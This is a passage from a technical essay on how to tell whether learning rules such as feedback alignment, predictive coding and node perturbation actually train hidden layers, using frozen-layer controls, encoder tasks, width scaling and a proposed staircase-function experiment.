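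Leutenegger has since added notices to these papers stating that the untrained network's lead depends on how the data are analyzed. The evidence is in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), which compares 28 ways of analyzing the same data. Five clearly favored the untrained network, nine clearly favored backpropagation, and 14 were inconclusive.

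Much of the difference came from how the analysis treated the brain's average response. Each voxel, a small volume of the brain image, has its own typical response level, and together these levels form a pattern common to all photographs. If the analysis leaves this pattern in, any two strong responses look similar, whatever the photographs show. The table of differences then mostly reflects how strongly V1 responds to each photograph. The untrained network's table also depended heavily on response strength, more than the trained network's did, so it matched V1's table better.

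Leutenegger confirmed this with a second data set from eight people. With the data set's standard normalization, which removes each voxel's average, none of the 28 analyses clearly favored the untrained network. With the average left in, the untrained network led by 0.116, and led for all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength from both tables turned this lead into a deficit of 0.009. It is still unclear why, in the first data set, the untrained network also led under a different measure of distance that the common pattern does not affect.

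Leutenegger also fitted a linear readout that predicted each voxel's response from the first convolutional layer. This is much closer to a frozen-hidden control, since the network trained by backpropagation and the untrained network both get a fitted readout, and only the first has trained filters. The trained network predicted responses better in both data sets. In the second, with the filter responses averaged over a 4-by-4 grid, its predictions had a typical correlation of 0.395 with the real responses. The untrained network reached 0.342, or 87% of that score. Simple measurements of brightness and contrast did better than both networks, at 0.417.

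Training helped more consistently in brain areas that respond to objects. The network trained with backpropagation matched these areas better than the untrained network did in both data sets, including after Leutenegger standardized the network's units. However, the first study found no significant differences among the four learning rules in these areas.

### What a score near the frozen control means

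Suppose a learning rule scores about the same as a control network whose hidden layer is frozen, with the same architecture, width, starting weights and readout training. The score gives no evidence that the rule trained the hidden layer usefully, because training only the readout could have produced it. The hidden layer may still have changed during training.

Nam and colleagues trained a wide network on MNIST, and its representation changed greatly even though its frozen features were enough to fit the training data. Feature learning can also make a fully connected network less accurate on images, so a rule could reshape the hidden layer and still score no higher than the control. When the control is already near the best possible score, as on MNIST with patches, a real improvement may be too small to detect.

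A score clearly above the control is evidence that the hidden-layer updates helped, although with backpropagation they could have helped through lazy training. A score clearly below the control suggests that the updates hurt performance, perhaps by changing the hidden layer faster than the readout could adapt.

These conclusions depend on a well-matched control. In Leutenegger's experiment, feedback alignment scored 18 points lower than predictive coding, whose filters hardly moved. Feedback alignment may have damaged its filters, but its network's larger initial random weights or different optimizer could also account for some of the gap.

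## What does a test at the smallest workable width measure?

A frozen-hidden control is easiest to interpret when it fails outright, because any success by the trained network must then come from training the hidden layer. Making the layer narrow can cause this failure, which avoids having to interpret a small gap, such as 0.4 points on MNIST. But a very narrow layer also makes training harder, by an amount that depends on the learning rule.

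### Encoder tasks

In an encoder task, a network has to pass a message through a few hidden units and reproduce it on the other side. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) used this task to test its learning rule because the best solution is obvious to a person but hard for a network to discover. The network had two groups of visible units that could communicate only through the hidden units. Each training pattern turned on one unit in the first group and the corresponding unit in the second. An "8-3-8 encoder" has eight units in each visible group and three hidden units between them.

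The units of a Boltzmann machine switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the units they connect to. The learning rule compares how often two connected units are on together while the training patterns hold the visible units fixed with how often they are on together while the network runs freely. If the first frequency is higher, the weight between the units goes up, and if it is lower, the weight goes down. The rule uses only information available at that connection.

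Three on/off units have exactly eight possible states, so an 8-3-8 encoder has to give every pattern a different state and leave none unused. These were the results:

| Encoder | Runs | Outcome | Median training cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-2-4 | 250 | Four different codes in every run | 110 |
| 4-3-4 | 200 | Four codes in every run, each pair differing in at least two units | 270 |
| 8-3-8 | 20 | Eight different codes in 16 runs, seven in the other four | 1,570 for all eight |

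Chance can't explain these scores. If each pattern received a random code, the four codes would all be different in 9% of 4-2-4 networks, and the eight codes would all be different in only 0.24% of 8-3-8 networks.

The four incomplete runs got stuck at solutions with seven codes. Ackley and colleagues note that such solutions are far more numerous than complete ones and almost as good on the measure the rule improves. They suggest that large networks may need enough spare units that no single one is essential. A 40-10-40 encoder, with nearly twice the minimum number of hidden units, learned to complete 98.6% of its patterns correctly.

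Encoders later became a standard way to compare the speed of training methods. Hamey (1991), in *Benchmarking Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, describes a 1988 study in which Scott Fahlman trained a 10-5-10 encoder with backpropagation. Each of the ten outputs had to be right on its own, with values below 0.4 counted as 0 and values above 0.6 as 1. Fahlman restarted failed runs and included their time in the total. Training took an average of 129 passes through the data over 25 runs. Hamey repeated the test with 1,000 runs, which all succeeded and took an average of 124 passes.

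### The eight-pattern encoder, width by width

Whether an encoder tests hidden-layer learning depends on its width and on how one reads its outputs. The encoder described here has eight inputs, N hidden units and eight outputs. Each input pattern is one-hot, with a single 1 and seven 0s. The hidden activity for a pattern is its code, a point in N-dimensional space. The code for pattern 3 depends only on the weights from input 3 and the hidden units' thresholds, so training can move one pattern's code without moving the others.

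Suppose each output turns on when a weighted sum of the hidden activities exceeds its threshold. Output 3 must be on for pattern 3 and off for the other seven, so a flat boundary must separate code 3 from the others. Such a boundary exists exactly when code 3 is a corner of the codes' convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all eight points. If code 3 were an average of other codes, its weighted sum would be the same average of theirs, so it could not be above the threshold while theirs were all below it.

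With seven hidden units, eight points in general position form the seven-dimensional version of a triangle, and all of them are corners. Random codes therefore work except in coincidences, such as when two patterns leave every ReLU unit at zero. With three units, the eight corners of a cube work, but a random set of codes may have a point inside the hull. With two units, the codes can sit on a circle. *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem* (Kruglyak, 1990) showed that two hidden units are enough for any number of patterns, and *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N* (Phatak and colleagues, 1993) proved that two are necessary for more than two patterns. With one unit, all the codes lie on a line, so only the two at the ends can be corners.

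How often does a frozen layer succeed between these extremes? If the random codes come from a bell-shaped distribution, the geometry of random points gives the average number of corners:

| Hidden units | Random codes that are corners, out of 8 | Can trained codes solve the task? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 7.8 | Yes |
| 5 | 7.98 | Yes |
| 6 | 7.999 | Yes |
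| 7 | 8 | Yes |

The frozen layer does surprisingly well. At width 3, the average shortfall is 0.92 codes, so at least 7% of random layers have no shortfall. At width 5, at least 98% allow a perfect readout. For the 10-5-10 encoder, the same calculation gives an average of 9.9 corners out of ten, and at least 91% of random layers would suffice. Success on Fahlman's benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a rule trains hidden units, although the benchmark may still be useful for measuring speed.

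Width 2 is a much stricter test. If the random codes are spread evenly over a square, the chance that all eight are corners of their convex hull is 0.7%, by a formula that Pavel Valtr proved in 1995. At widths 3 and 4, an experimenter can check each random start before training and exclude those whose codes are already corners. A success then proves that the rule moved the codes usefully, but perhaps not far, because a code just inside the hull needs only a small push to become a corner.

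### What counts as a correct output

Many programs that evaluate classifiers simply pick the output with the highest value. Under this winner-takes-all readout, the eight-pattern encoder no longer tests the hidden layer at all. Let c_j be the code of pattern j, and give output j the score

$$s_j(c)=c_j\cdot c-\tfrac12|c_j|^2=\tfrac12|c|^2-\tfrac12|c-c_j|^2$$

The first form is a weighted sum with a threshold, so an ordinary readout can compute it. The second shows that the code nearest to c gets the highest score. Each pattern therefore scores higher than any other pattern at its own output, as long as no two patterns have the same code.

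This works even with a single hidden unit. Suppose three patterns have the random codes 1, 2 and 4. For the pattern with code 2, the output scores are 1.5, 2 and 0, so the correct output has the highest score. The same is true for the other two patterns. Training only the readout with the cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so gradient descent will eventually find a readout that classifies every pattern correctly, though it may take a long time if two codes are very close.

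A stricter criterion also stops the test from distinguishing trained codes from random ones. Suppose the outputs are plain weighted sums that must equal exactly 1 or 0. The table of correct outputs has eight linearly independent rows, and a network with N hidden units and a threshold can produce at most N + 1. Even trained codes therefore need seven hidden units, and random codes already work at that width.

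| Criterion for the outputs | Smallest width where random codes always work | Smallest width where trained codes can work |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 or 0, without a nonlinearity | 7 | 7 |
| On the right side of separate thresholds | 7 | 2 |
| Highest output wins | 1 | 1 |

Only separate thresholds leave a range of widths where training the hidden layer can make the difference. Narrowness alone is not enough.

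The size of the smallest encoder also depends on what counts as a solution. *How to solve the N-bit encoder problem with just one hidden unit* (Stork and Allen, 1993) and *How to Solve the N-Bit Encoder Problem with One Hidden Unit* (Liang and colleagues, 1995) present solutions with one hidden unit. A single hidden unit places all the patterns on a line, where a threshold on one weighted sum per output can separate only the pattern at either end from the rest. These solutions must therefore use or read the outputs in some other way.

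In a small experiment by an AI coding agent, cybertronai's *8-3-8 backprop encoder*, the success rate depended on the criterion. The agent trained an 8-3-8 network by backpropagation from 30 random starts. Every run reached 100% accuracy when the highest output was taken as the answer, but that is not evidence that the hidden layer learned. When the agent rounded each hidden unit's activity to 0 or 1, all eight codes were different in only 21 runs. In most of the others, two patterns shared a rounded code. Requiring different rounded codes tests the hidden layer directly, but it is stricter than the task requires, since two codes can round to the same corner of the cube and still both be corners of the hull.

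### Two meanings of "smallest width"

A network's smallest workable width can mean the smallest width at which some set of weights solves the task, or the smallest at which a particular learning rule finds such weights. The first width is two hidden units for the eight-pattern encoder with separate thresholds. The second also depends on the starting weights, the step size, the time limit and how often the rule has to succeed.

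Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, warned that a network with the known minimum number of hidden units is more likely to get stuck in a local minimum or on a plateau, where the loss hardly slopes. With fewer units, each one also has to be more precise, as the eight-pattern encoder shows. If all the codes have length 1, the distance from a code to the hull of the others is 1.14 for the best arrangement at width 7, 0.67 for a cube at width 3 and 0.29 for eight evenly spaced points on a circle at width 2. With 100 points on the circle, it is only 0.002. A solution with two hidden units exists for any number of patterns, but the readout has to magnify smaller differences as the number grows.

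Kruschke preferred to keep many units and make them share a few input dimensions, so that the layer would generalize like a narrow one but tolerate noise and damage better. Such a layer would not replace a narrow one in a test of learning rules, because the network can solve the encoder problem with the hidden layer frozen. A thousand nonlinear units with different thresholds can turn eight points in three dimensions into eight points in general position, and training the readout is then enough.

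The exclusive-or task (XOR), in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows how much success at the minimum width depends on the random start. Hamey found that backpropagation with two hidden units and well-tuned settings solved it within 2,000 passes through the data in 76% of runs. A statistical model of the remaining runs predicted that 93% of all runs would eventually succeed. By that estimate, a successful run would take 409 passes on average. Because a few unlucky starts took up much of that time, abandoning each run after 49 passes and restarting reduced the average to 59 passes per trained network, including the failed runs.

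The time limit can reverse a comparison. Hamey also trained XOR networks with descending epsilon, a variant of backpropagation. In one pair of settings, descending epsilon solved XOR in more runs than ordinary backpropagation within 10,000 passes, but in fewer within 3,000. A result at the smallest width therefore needs many random starts and more than one time limit.

Even 20 or 30 starts leave a lot of uncertainty about the success rate. The Boltzmann machine succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. That range includes the 70% that backpropagation reached in the AI agent's experiment, so the two results don't show which rule is more reliable. Their different time limits and criteria make the comparison even less certain.

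Wider networks depend less on luck because they have more random units. If 1% of random units start close enough to a useful feature to learn it, a layer of 10 units has a 10% chance of containing at least one. With 100 units, the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports an effect of this kind on sparse parities, where the label is the parity of only a few of the inputs. Wider networks learned the task from fewer examples, and the paper describes width as a parallel search for lucky units.

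Theory has the same gap between the solutions that exist and the ones training finds. In *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (2021), Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can have fewer hidden units than training examples and still fit them all. About 2m/d smooth hidden units are enough for m examples with d inputs each, or 20 units for 1,000 examples with 100 inputs. They also found a region of weights with no bad local minima, but could not show that ordinary gradient descent stays inside it. In their experiments, a method that kept the weights in this region trained narrow networks much better than ordinary gradient descent.

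When a learning rule fails at the smallest width, running backpropagation from the same starting weights helps show whether the rule's hidden-layer signals caused the failure. If backpropagation also fails from most of these starting points, the task mostly tests optimization.

### Why narrow layers are hard for random feedback

Feedback alignment has a further problem in narrow layers. Its forward weights have to fit the task and also come to match the fixed feedback weights, and a small layer may not have enough freedom to do both.

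Launay and colleagues measured this effect with direct feedback alignment on CIFAR-10, using a network with three layers of 800 units. They kept a random subset of the second layer's units from learning by setting the gradients for those units' weights to zero throughout training. Test accuracy and the layer's gradient alignment both rose with the number of trainable units, then leveled off at around 100.

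The experiment masked the gradients instead of removing units so that all 800 units still sent their activity to the third layer. A smaller layer would also have passed on less information about the image, so lower accuracy could have come from the missing information rather than from poor alignment.

The same choice makes the result hard to apply to a layer with only 100 units. In the masked layer, the other 700 units still supplied random features, and the layers above could learn to use them. Launay and colleagues gave this as the reason accuracy was already high with very few trainable units. A layer with only 100 units lacks those extra features, so it could do much worse. Launay and colleagues also expected the threshold of about 100 units to change with the difficulty of the task. Without a backpropagation run under the same masks, it is unclear how much of the early improvement came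 from better alignment and how much from having more trainable weights.

A linear network shows more exactly why the two demands conflict. With N hidden units and more than N outputs, changes in the hidden layer can move the output in only N independent directions, which the readout weights determine. To fit the task as well as possible, the readout should use the N most important directions, but these generally differ from the N directions that the random feedback weights transmit, which it should use to match the feedback. With at least as many hidden units as outputs, both sets can cover every direction and the conflict disappears.

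In *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, Hanut and Kadmon (2025) found that feedback alignment fails in linear networks with fewer hidden units than outputs. Errors in directions that the feedback does not transmit produce no hidden-layer update, so training can stop at a wrong solution. Backpropagation also misses some error directions in such a network, but only those that no change in hidden activity could correct at that moment.

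An 8-3-8 encoder has fewer hidden units than outputs, so random feedback transmits at most three of the eight error directions. The linear result doesn't carry over directly, because the encoder's outputs have thresholds and all of its patterns are equally important. Still, a failure of feedback alignment at width 3 might be weak evidence of how it would do with 100 hidden units.

### How much feedback does a hidden layer need?

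A narrow layer restricts the forward signal and the error signal at the same time. Hanut and Kadmon separated these two restrictions by keeping the layers wide and restricting only the feedback. They wrote each feedback matrix as a product, B = QP, where P reduces the error to r numbers and Q distributes those numbers to all the hidden units.

When r was smaller than the number of outputs, fixed random matrices failed even in a linear network. Training Q alone was not enough, because P also had to learn the directions in which the error varied most. Both matrices can learn from signals available at their own connections, and the rule never copies the forward weights.

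In networks with four layers of 512 ReLU units, trained on CIFAR-10, this rule matched backpropagation with r = 10, the number of classes. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with 50, 75 and 100 classes, it matched backpropagation once r equaled the number of classes. Convolutional networks and a small transformer also trained well on CIFAR-10 with r at about 10. Narrowing the network hurt performance much more than narrowing the feedback, so the networks were still using their width.

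These results refine the explanation for why random feedback fails in narrow layers. The hidden layer needs an error signal in the right few directions, but not a detailed signal for every unit. The masked network's plateau at around 100 trainable units probably reflects how many adjustable units a layer needs when the feedback is fixed and only the forward weights can adapt. The plateau was not a limit on the size of the error signal, because direct feedback alignment on CIFAR-10 sends at most ten independent numbers to each layer, as there are only ten outputs.

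Restricting the feedback also changed what the hidden units learned. In earlier research on vision networks, putting a narrow layer after the model retina made the retina's units respond to a small spot and its surroundings, as in mammals, rather than to edges at a particular orientation. Hanut and Kadmon got the same spot-like responses in a network with only wide layers by restricting just the feedback. When they kept the narrow layer but sent the retina a full error signal, its units responded to edges. An unusual representation in a narrow network may therefore result from the restricted error signal rather than from the network's limited capacity to carry information.

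### Why narrow layers favor perturbation rules

Some learning rules have the opposite bias and look better in small networks. Perturbation rules, for example, use no feedback weights. Node perturbation adds a little random noise to the input of every hidden unit and measures whether the loss rises or falls. If the loss falls, the rule changes each unit's weights to push its input in the same direction as the noise did, and if the loss rises, it changes them the opposite way.

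Let g be the true gradient with respect to the inputs of the N hidden units, and let z be a list of N independent random numbers with variance 1. For very small noise, the rule's estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g=(g\cdot z)\,z,\qquad \mathbb E[\hat g]=g,\qquad \mathbb E\,|\hat g|^2=(N+2)\,|g|^2$$

The estimate is right on average, but a single number, the change in the loss, has to provide the credit for all N units. Most of each update is noise from the other units. The squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages 1/N. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step size is N + 2 times smaller than for exact gradient descent, and so is the average progress per step:

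| Hidden units | Typical gradient alignment | Slowdown compared with the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 5 times |
| 100 | 0.10 | 102 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,002 times |

Werfel, Xie and Seung (2003) derived similar factors for linear networks with a single layer of weights, in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Linear Feedforward Networks*. At the best step size, node perturbation, which adds noise to the output units, was slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of those units. Weight perturbation, which adds noise to every weight, was slower by a further factor equal to the number of inputs. They cautioned that these factors depend on the inputs and the target function, and so don't apply to every problem.

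At width 3, node perturbation has only a small part of the disadvantage it would have in a large network, while random feedback may lose most of the error signal. A test on the 8-3-8 encoder could therefore rank node perturbation above feedback alignment, and the same test with 1,000 hidden units could reverse the order.

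## How can learning rules be compared fairly at larger widths?

Shrinking a network forces it to learn features, but it can also change which rules look good. Experimenters can instead keep the network wide and scale it so that its hidden layer still changes. For backpropagation, this means holding the richness γ₀ fixed as the width N grows, or using μP in a deep network. Other rules may need different scalings, and a rule that works with its own scaling can fail with the one meant for backpropagation.

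### Why backpropagation's step sizes don't suit every rule

Target propagation sends targets backward instead of errors. A second set of weights, the feedback network, learns to reconstruct each layer's activity from the activity of the layer above. The rule then moves the output slightly toward the correct answer, and the feedback network turns this improved output into a target for each hidden layer. Each layer's weights then change to bring its activity closer to its target.

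Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2024) derived feature-learning scalings for target propagation and predictive coding in *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width*. Target propagation needs different step sizes from backpropagation because its error signals are much larger. As in the derivation of μP, one step changes the total input to a unit in a later hidden layer by roughly the step size times the unit's error signal times N, the number of its incoming weights. Under μP, backpropagation's error signal is of order 1/N.

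For target propagation, take a single training example. Let h be the activity of the last hidden layer, f the output and f̂ the improved output. Apart from a small stabilizing term, the feedback weights that reconstruct h from f are h/f. The hidden layer's target is therefore ĥ = f̂h/f, and its error signal is

$$\hat h-h=\frac{\hat f-f}{f}\,h$$

If the output and its correction are of order 1, so is the signal at every hidden unit. That is N times larger than under backpropagation, and the step size has to make up for it:

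| Rule | Step size | Error signal | Incoming weights | Change in a unit's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, own step size | 1 | 1/N | N | 1 |
| Target propagation, backpropagation's step size | 1 | 1 | N | N |
| Target propagation, own step size | 1/N | 1 | N | 1 |
| Backpropagation, target propagation's step size | 1/N | 1/N | N | 1/N |

With 1,000 hidden units, using backpropagation's step size for the other learning rule would change each unit's input by about 1,000 in one step, when the inputs are about 1 in size. Backpropagation with the other rule's step size would train little more than its readout.

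Target propagation's scaling also uses different starting readout weights, of order 1/√N, a size at which stable training by backpropagation is lazy. Under backpropagation, the units' effects on the output add up, so each unit's change has to stay small. Target propagation computes the changes from its feedback weights instead of the readout weights, so the effects partly cancel, and the hidden layer can change by order 1 without the output diverging. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that target propagation has no lazy regime. Their derivation covers only the first training step and assumes a linear feedback network, but in their experiments the best step size carried over between widths. Haas and colleagues similarly point out that under backpropagation, how strongly such effects add up depends on the training dynamics, not on the parameterization, so a new learning rule needs its own analysis.

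Feedback alignment has one more quantity to scale, the size of the feedback weights. Suppose the readout weights start at order 1/N, as in μP, but the experimenter draws the feedback weights at the usual size of 1/√N. The error signals are then √N times too large, which is 100 times too large in a network with 10,000 units.

### Predictive coding at large width and depth

Predictive coding trains a network in two phases. It first holds the output at its target and adjusts the hidden activities to reduce the mismatches between each layer's activity and the prediction from the layer below. It then changes the weights to reduce the remaining mismatches.

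Ishikawa and colleagues found that the right step sizes depend on how heavily the first phase weights the mismatch at the output. Backpropagation's step sizes work if this weighting stays fixed as N grows, but the hidden layers need step sizes N times smaller if it grows in proportion to N. The heavier weighting helps because the readout weights of a wide network are so small that the output would otherwise barely influence the hidden activities. In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, either weighting worked when the activities started from an ordinary forward pass. When they didn't, wider networks reliably did better only with the heavier weighting.

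Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, weighted every layer's mismatch equally. For linear networks, they proved that the scalings that give stable feature learning are then exactly those for backpropagation. They also showed why the two rules become the same in wide networks. Once the activities have settled, predictive coding minimizes the ordinary loss divided by a factor s, which for one hidden layer is

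$$s=1+\frac{\alpha^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i^2\;\approx\;1+\frac{1}{\gamma_0^2N}$$

With γ₀ = 1, s starts at about 1.1 with 10 hidden units and 1.001 with 1,000, so the division makes almost no difference in the wide network. In experiments with convolutional networks and small transformers, the rules' gradients aligned almost perfectly when the width far exceeded the depth and the activities had time to settle. These runs lasted only 100 weight updates, partly because the activities in the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 adjustments to settle.

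Predictive coding had often failed in very deep networks. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) combined it with a version of μP for deep networks and trained fully connected networks of up to 128 layers, with skip connections that carry each layer's input past it. These networks reached about 98% on MNIST in five passes through the data, and the best step sizes for both weights and activities carried over from small networks to wider and deeper ones. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to scaling. But 98% on MNIST is weak evidence that the hidden layers learned useful features, because random features also do well there.

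### Checking that a network learned features

A good scaling makes feature learning possible, but experimenters still need to check that it happened. One check is how far the feature kernel, the hidden layer's table of similarities, moved during training. Another is how well that table matches the labels:

$$A=\frac{\mathbf y^{\top}K\,\mathbf y}{\|K\|\,|\mathbf y|^2}$$

K is the table, **y** is the list of targets, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. A equals 1 when the similarities depend only on the targets. For the earlier exactly solvable network, with four examples, targets of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and γ₀ = 1, the two measures give:

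| Rule | Movement of the kernel | A before training | A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Error-modulated Hebbian rule | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Movement here is the square root of the summed squared changes in the kernel. The Hebbian rule produces the most movement, but none of it makes the kernel match the labels better.

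Even a good match can come from memorization. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained networks on real labels and on randomly shuffled ones. On CIFAR-10, neither the change in the tangent kernel nor a measure of how few features the output relied on distinguished the two cases. Calculating A on examples outside the training set would help, since a memorized label gives no information about a new image.

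Gradient alignment measures the quality of the error signal, not the result of training. Under backpropagation it is always 1, even in a lazy network. Averaging it over layers can also hide poor alignment in some of them. In the four-layer convolutional networks of Boeshertz and colleagues, feedback alignment gave good alignment in the upper layers but not in the lower ones. Low alignment isn't necessarily a fault in target propagation, because that rule isn't designed to follow the gradient.

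A linearized copy of a network shows how well the network could have performed without learning features. Göring and colleagues fit this copy by kernel regression with the network's NTK at initialization, then subtract the trained network's test error from the copy's. On staircase functions, in which each term builds on a simpler one, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the copy's with more than about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed about equally well up to about 10,000 examples, so a small training set can hide the benefit of learned features.

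For other rules, the copy should use the rule's own effective NTK. In a wide network trained with feedback alignment, only the readout part of that kernel remains, so the copy is practically the same as the frozen-hidden control. The comparison can miss changes in the representation that don't improve the test score.

The remaining check is transfer, which tests whether a new readout for a second task does better on the trained hidden layer than on the untrained one. This tests directly whether the features are useful, but only for that second task. A layer with one feature for each digit, like the one Nam and colleagues found, could do badly on a task about pen-stroke thickness even though it learned the digits very well.

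### A worked design

A suitable task should defeat the frozen-hidden control over a wide range of widths but need only a few trained units. One candidate is a staircase function of 30 inputs, each 1 or −1:

$$y=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

The other 27 inputs are irrelevant. Eight ReLU units with thresholds are enough to compute the function, one for each combination of values of the three relevant inputs. The function has a single output, which also avoids the conflict that arises with random feedback when there are fewer hidden units than outputs.

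A frozen layer has to cover every product that might matter, because its random weights don't favor the relevant inputs. There are 30 single inputs, 435 products of two inputs and 4,060 products of three, all uncorrelated with one another. On average, N random features can therefore capture at most a fraction N/435 of any particular product of two, and N/4,060 of any product of three. Each of the function's three terms supplies a third of its variance, which gives these limits:

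| Hidden units | Least variance a frozen layer leaves unexplained, on average |
|---|---|
| 16 | 81% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 25% |
| 8,192 | no limit from this argument |

If success means explaining more than 90% of the variance on new examples, the control should fail at the three smaller widths and might succeed at 8,192.

The experiment could compare backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and node perturbation at these four widths and at γ₀ = 0.1, 1 and 10, a total of 48 combinations. The control, which freezes the hidden weights, adds only four more because its output scale has the same effect as the step size. Each combination is tuned separately, for example by trying seven settings with five random starts each, and then run from 50 new random starts at the best setting. That comes to 4,420 runs of small networks.

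Separate tuning matters because the best step size varies greatly with richness, γ₀. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, trained networks by backpropagation over ten orders of magnitude of richness. In the lazy regime, the best step size grew as γ₀², so a tenfold increase in richness required a hundredfold increase in step size. In very rich networks it grew as γ₀^(2/L), where L is the number of layers of weights, so the same increase in richness required a tenfold increase in step size with two layers and about a threefold increase with four.

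Very rich networks also spent a long time on a plateau before their loss fell. When training stopped too early, they looked worse than less rich networks, but with enough fresh data they usually did as well or better. The time limit must therefore be long enough for the slowest combinations.

Some rules have settings that backpropagation lacks, such as the size of the noise in node perturbation. Each rule should get the same number of tuning runs, spread over whichever settings matter for it. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) reports that one such setting determined whether a wide network with five hidden layers trained successfully. Training failed with one random perturbation per update but became stable when each update averaged four.

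Reusing a step size tuned on a narrow network would save many runs at larger widths, but according to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), nobody has proved in general that the best step size carries over, even for backpropagation. The experimenter should therefore check the best step size for each rule on at least one other width.

The main result would be a graph of success rate against width. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) did something similar, repeating each setting 20 times and plotting the share of runs that ended in a numerical error. An average score would be less informative, because a rule that gets halfway in every run could score the same as one that succeeds in half its runs and fails in the rest. With 50 starts, an observed success rate of 80% is consistent with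 a true rate of about 67% to 89%, so a small difference between rules would be weak evidence that one is better.

### How to read four possible results

If every rule matches the control and succeeds at 8,192 units, this shows only that the readout can solve the task by itself. If they all match it but fail at 1,024 units, backpropagation has failed too, so the likely cause is the tuning, the time limit or the scaling. Measuring how far the kernel moves would help narrow this down. If it hardly moved even at γ₀ = 10, the step size was probably too small or the scaling was wrong.

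If all the rules beat the control by the same amount with 1,024 units and γ₀ = 1, that would be good evidence that each of them trained the hidden layer usefully. Predictive coding and backpropagation should tie because they make nearly the same updates at this width. The other rules may tie because the task is too easy to reveal a difference, and adding a fourth term to the staircase would make it harder.

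At γ₀ = 0.1, beating the control is weaker evidence of feature learning. A network with 1,024 units has about 31,000 tangent features, which might be enough for backpropagation to succeed with little change in the network's representation. Feedback alignment can hardly use these features, so a gap between the two rules at this setting wouldn't show that backpropagation learned better ones.

The rules might instead differ at 16 units and tie at larger widths. If they tie at 128 and 1,024 units while the control fails, all of them can learn the features, but some need extra units to do it reliably. If they tie only at 8,192 units, where the control also succeeds, the readout may mask a real difference.

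If one rule outperforms another at every width, with γ₀ fixed and the control failing, that would be the best evidence that it trains hidden layers better. Neither a shortage of units nor lazy training would explain the gap. The experimenter would still need to confirm that the weaker rule changes the hidden layer by a similar amount at every width. If it doesn't, its scaling may be wrong.

Speed could also explain the gap. By the earlier estimate, node perturbation is about 18 times slower than exact gradient descent with 16 hidden units and about 1,000 times slower with 1,024, so it could fail at the larger width only because training stopped too soon.

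### Do results from tiny networks carry over?

Brains and practical networks are much wider than 16 units. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz cite 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron in the brain, compared with six layers of cortex. Vyas and colleagues note that the language model GPT-3 is up to 12,288 units wide. A rule that fails in a narrow network might work well at these widths.

A difference between learning rules found at 16 units might not exist at 10,000, because predictive coding can differ from backpropagation in a narrow network and become nearly identical to it in a wide one. Boeshertz and colleagues note that adding channels also narrows the gap between feedback alignment and backpropagation, although the gap remains large in deep networks.

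A narrow test isolates one ability, building the features a task needs when random ones are not enough. A wide network can do well without this ability, as one with a frozen layer of 8,192 units might on the staircase task. This is a good reason to run narrow tests, but not to use their results to rank rules for large networks. A rule that fails with 16 units may only need more units, and one that succeeds may become too slow or unstable as the network grows.

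Testing several widths at a fixed γ₀ addresses much of the worry, and the largest network may not need to be very large. Vyas and colleagues found that μP networks of commonly used widths already behaved like much wider ones. But those networks learned by backpropagation, so for any other rule, experimenters would have to find the width at which the results stop changing.
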